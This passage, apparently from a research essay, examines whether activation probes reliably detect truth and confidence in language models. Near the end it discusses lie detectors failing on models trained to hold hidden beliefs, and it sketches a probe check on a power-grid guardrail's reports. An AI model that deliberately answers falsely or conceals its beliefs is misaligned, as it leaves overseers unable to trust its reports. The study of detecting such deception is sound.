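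Wording can also affect how well probes separate true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) rewrote statements with typos or unusual word order, or translated them into French and Spanish, then measured how unexpected each version was to the model and trained new probes on it. True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less expected, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Because each version had its own probes, the problem probably lay in the activations rather than in a failure of the probes to transfer. This is only indirect evidence about new topics, since the study varied the wording and not the subject. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that confidence probes trained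 on textbook-style questions lost 0.095 of AUROC on average when the style changed.

Confidence probes can also succeed just by recognising hard questions. In a preregistered test, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found that measures of a model's internal activity added nothing detectable to a prediction based on the problem's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that such measures added little across questions, but could still help to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The result for answers to the same question is more encouraging, because difficulty can't explain it.

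### Evidence for and against a shared mechanism

A probe trained on some subjects would be good support for a shared mechanism if, without further changes, it stayed calibrated on new subjects, on questions that need more steps, and on claims where popular opinion or the model's output is wrong. It would have to do better than a classifier given only the question. Changing the activations along the probe's direction would also need to affect the model's answers in the same way on all these questions.

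If a probe trained on varied questions still failed on new kinds of question, while probes trained on those new kinds worked, that would be evidence against a shared mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if changing the activations along one probe's direction affected answers about, say, software but not answers about motives. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses the term "uniformity" to mean that a representation works the same way across subjects, and treats it as a matter of degree. The probe results so far fit partial uniformity, since probes transfer well among simple facts but poorly to multi-step problems and some kinds of lie.

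Even if a model's judgements of truth share a common direction, the model may reach them by different methods, some more reliable than others. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along subject-specific directions made a model favour correct answers more strongly, whereas pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse at doing so. The model may therefore record truth along the general direction without using that record to produce its answers.

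### What a probe adds on unchecked claims

Researchers can measure a probe's reliability only on claims they can check, and that reliability, like the model's own, may not carry over to claims they can't check. A probe can still add evidence if it tends to make different mistakes from the model. Mallen and colleagues point out that such a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources.

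Suppose 80% of the claims a model asserts are true, and a probe marks 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones as true. A claim the probe marks as true then has a 95% chance of being true, and one it marks as false has a 33% chance. If the probe only copied the model's output, it would mark every claim as true, and a claim it marked as true would have an 80% chance of being true. The chance would also be 80% if the probe marked 90% of both the true and the false claims as true. People can measure these rates on checked claims but have to assume that they hold for unchecked ones.

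Much of what a probe finds may already be available from the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half did not follow. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

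Forecasting results are more favourable to probes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that probes were much better calibrated than forecasting models' stated confidence. For two of the models, the researchers trained the probes on nearly 12,000 scored forecasts but left the models unchanged. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from that training, and a fairer comparison would use stated confidence corrected with the same outcomes. The probes also responded to changes in the evidence that the models' written reasoning left out, which is harder to explain by the training.

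Probes would be most valuable if they could expose a model that deliberately gives false answers, but the evidence that they can is weak. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

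The power grid's operators could still use a probe to check whether the guardrail behaves differently on blocked changes. They could train the probe on permitted changes, then compare its estimates with the guardrail's stated ones on permitted and blocked changes. If the two estimates usually differed by 0.2 percentage points on permitted changes but by 10 on blocked ones, at least one would be unreliable on blocked changes, and the operators could learn this without knowing what any blocked change would have done. Close agreement on blocked changes would be less informative, because the probe would have learned from the same permitted changes as the guardrail and would depend on the same network's activations.
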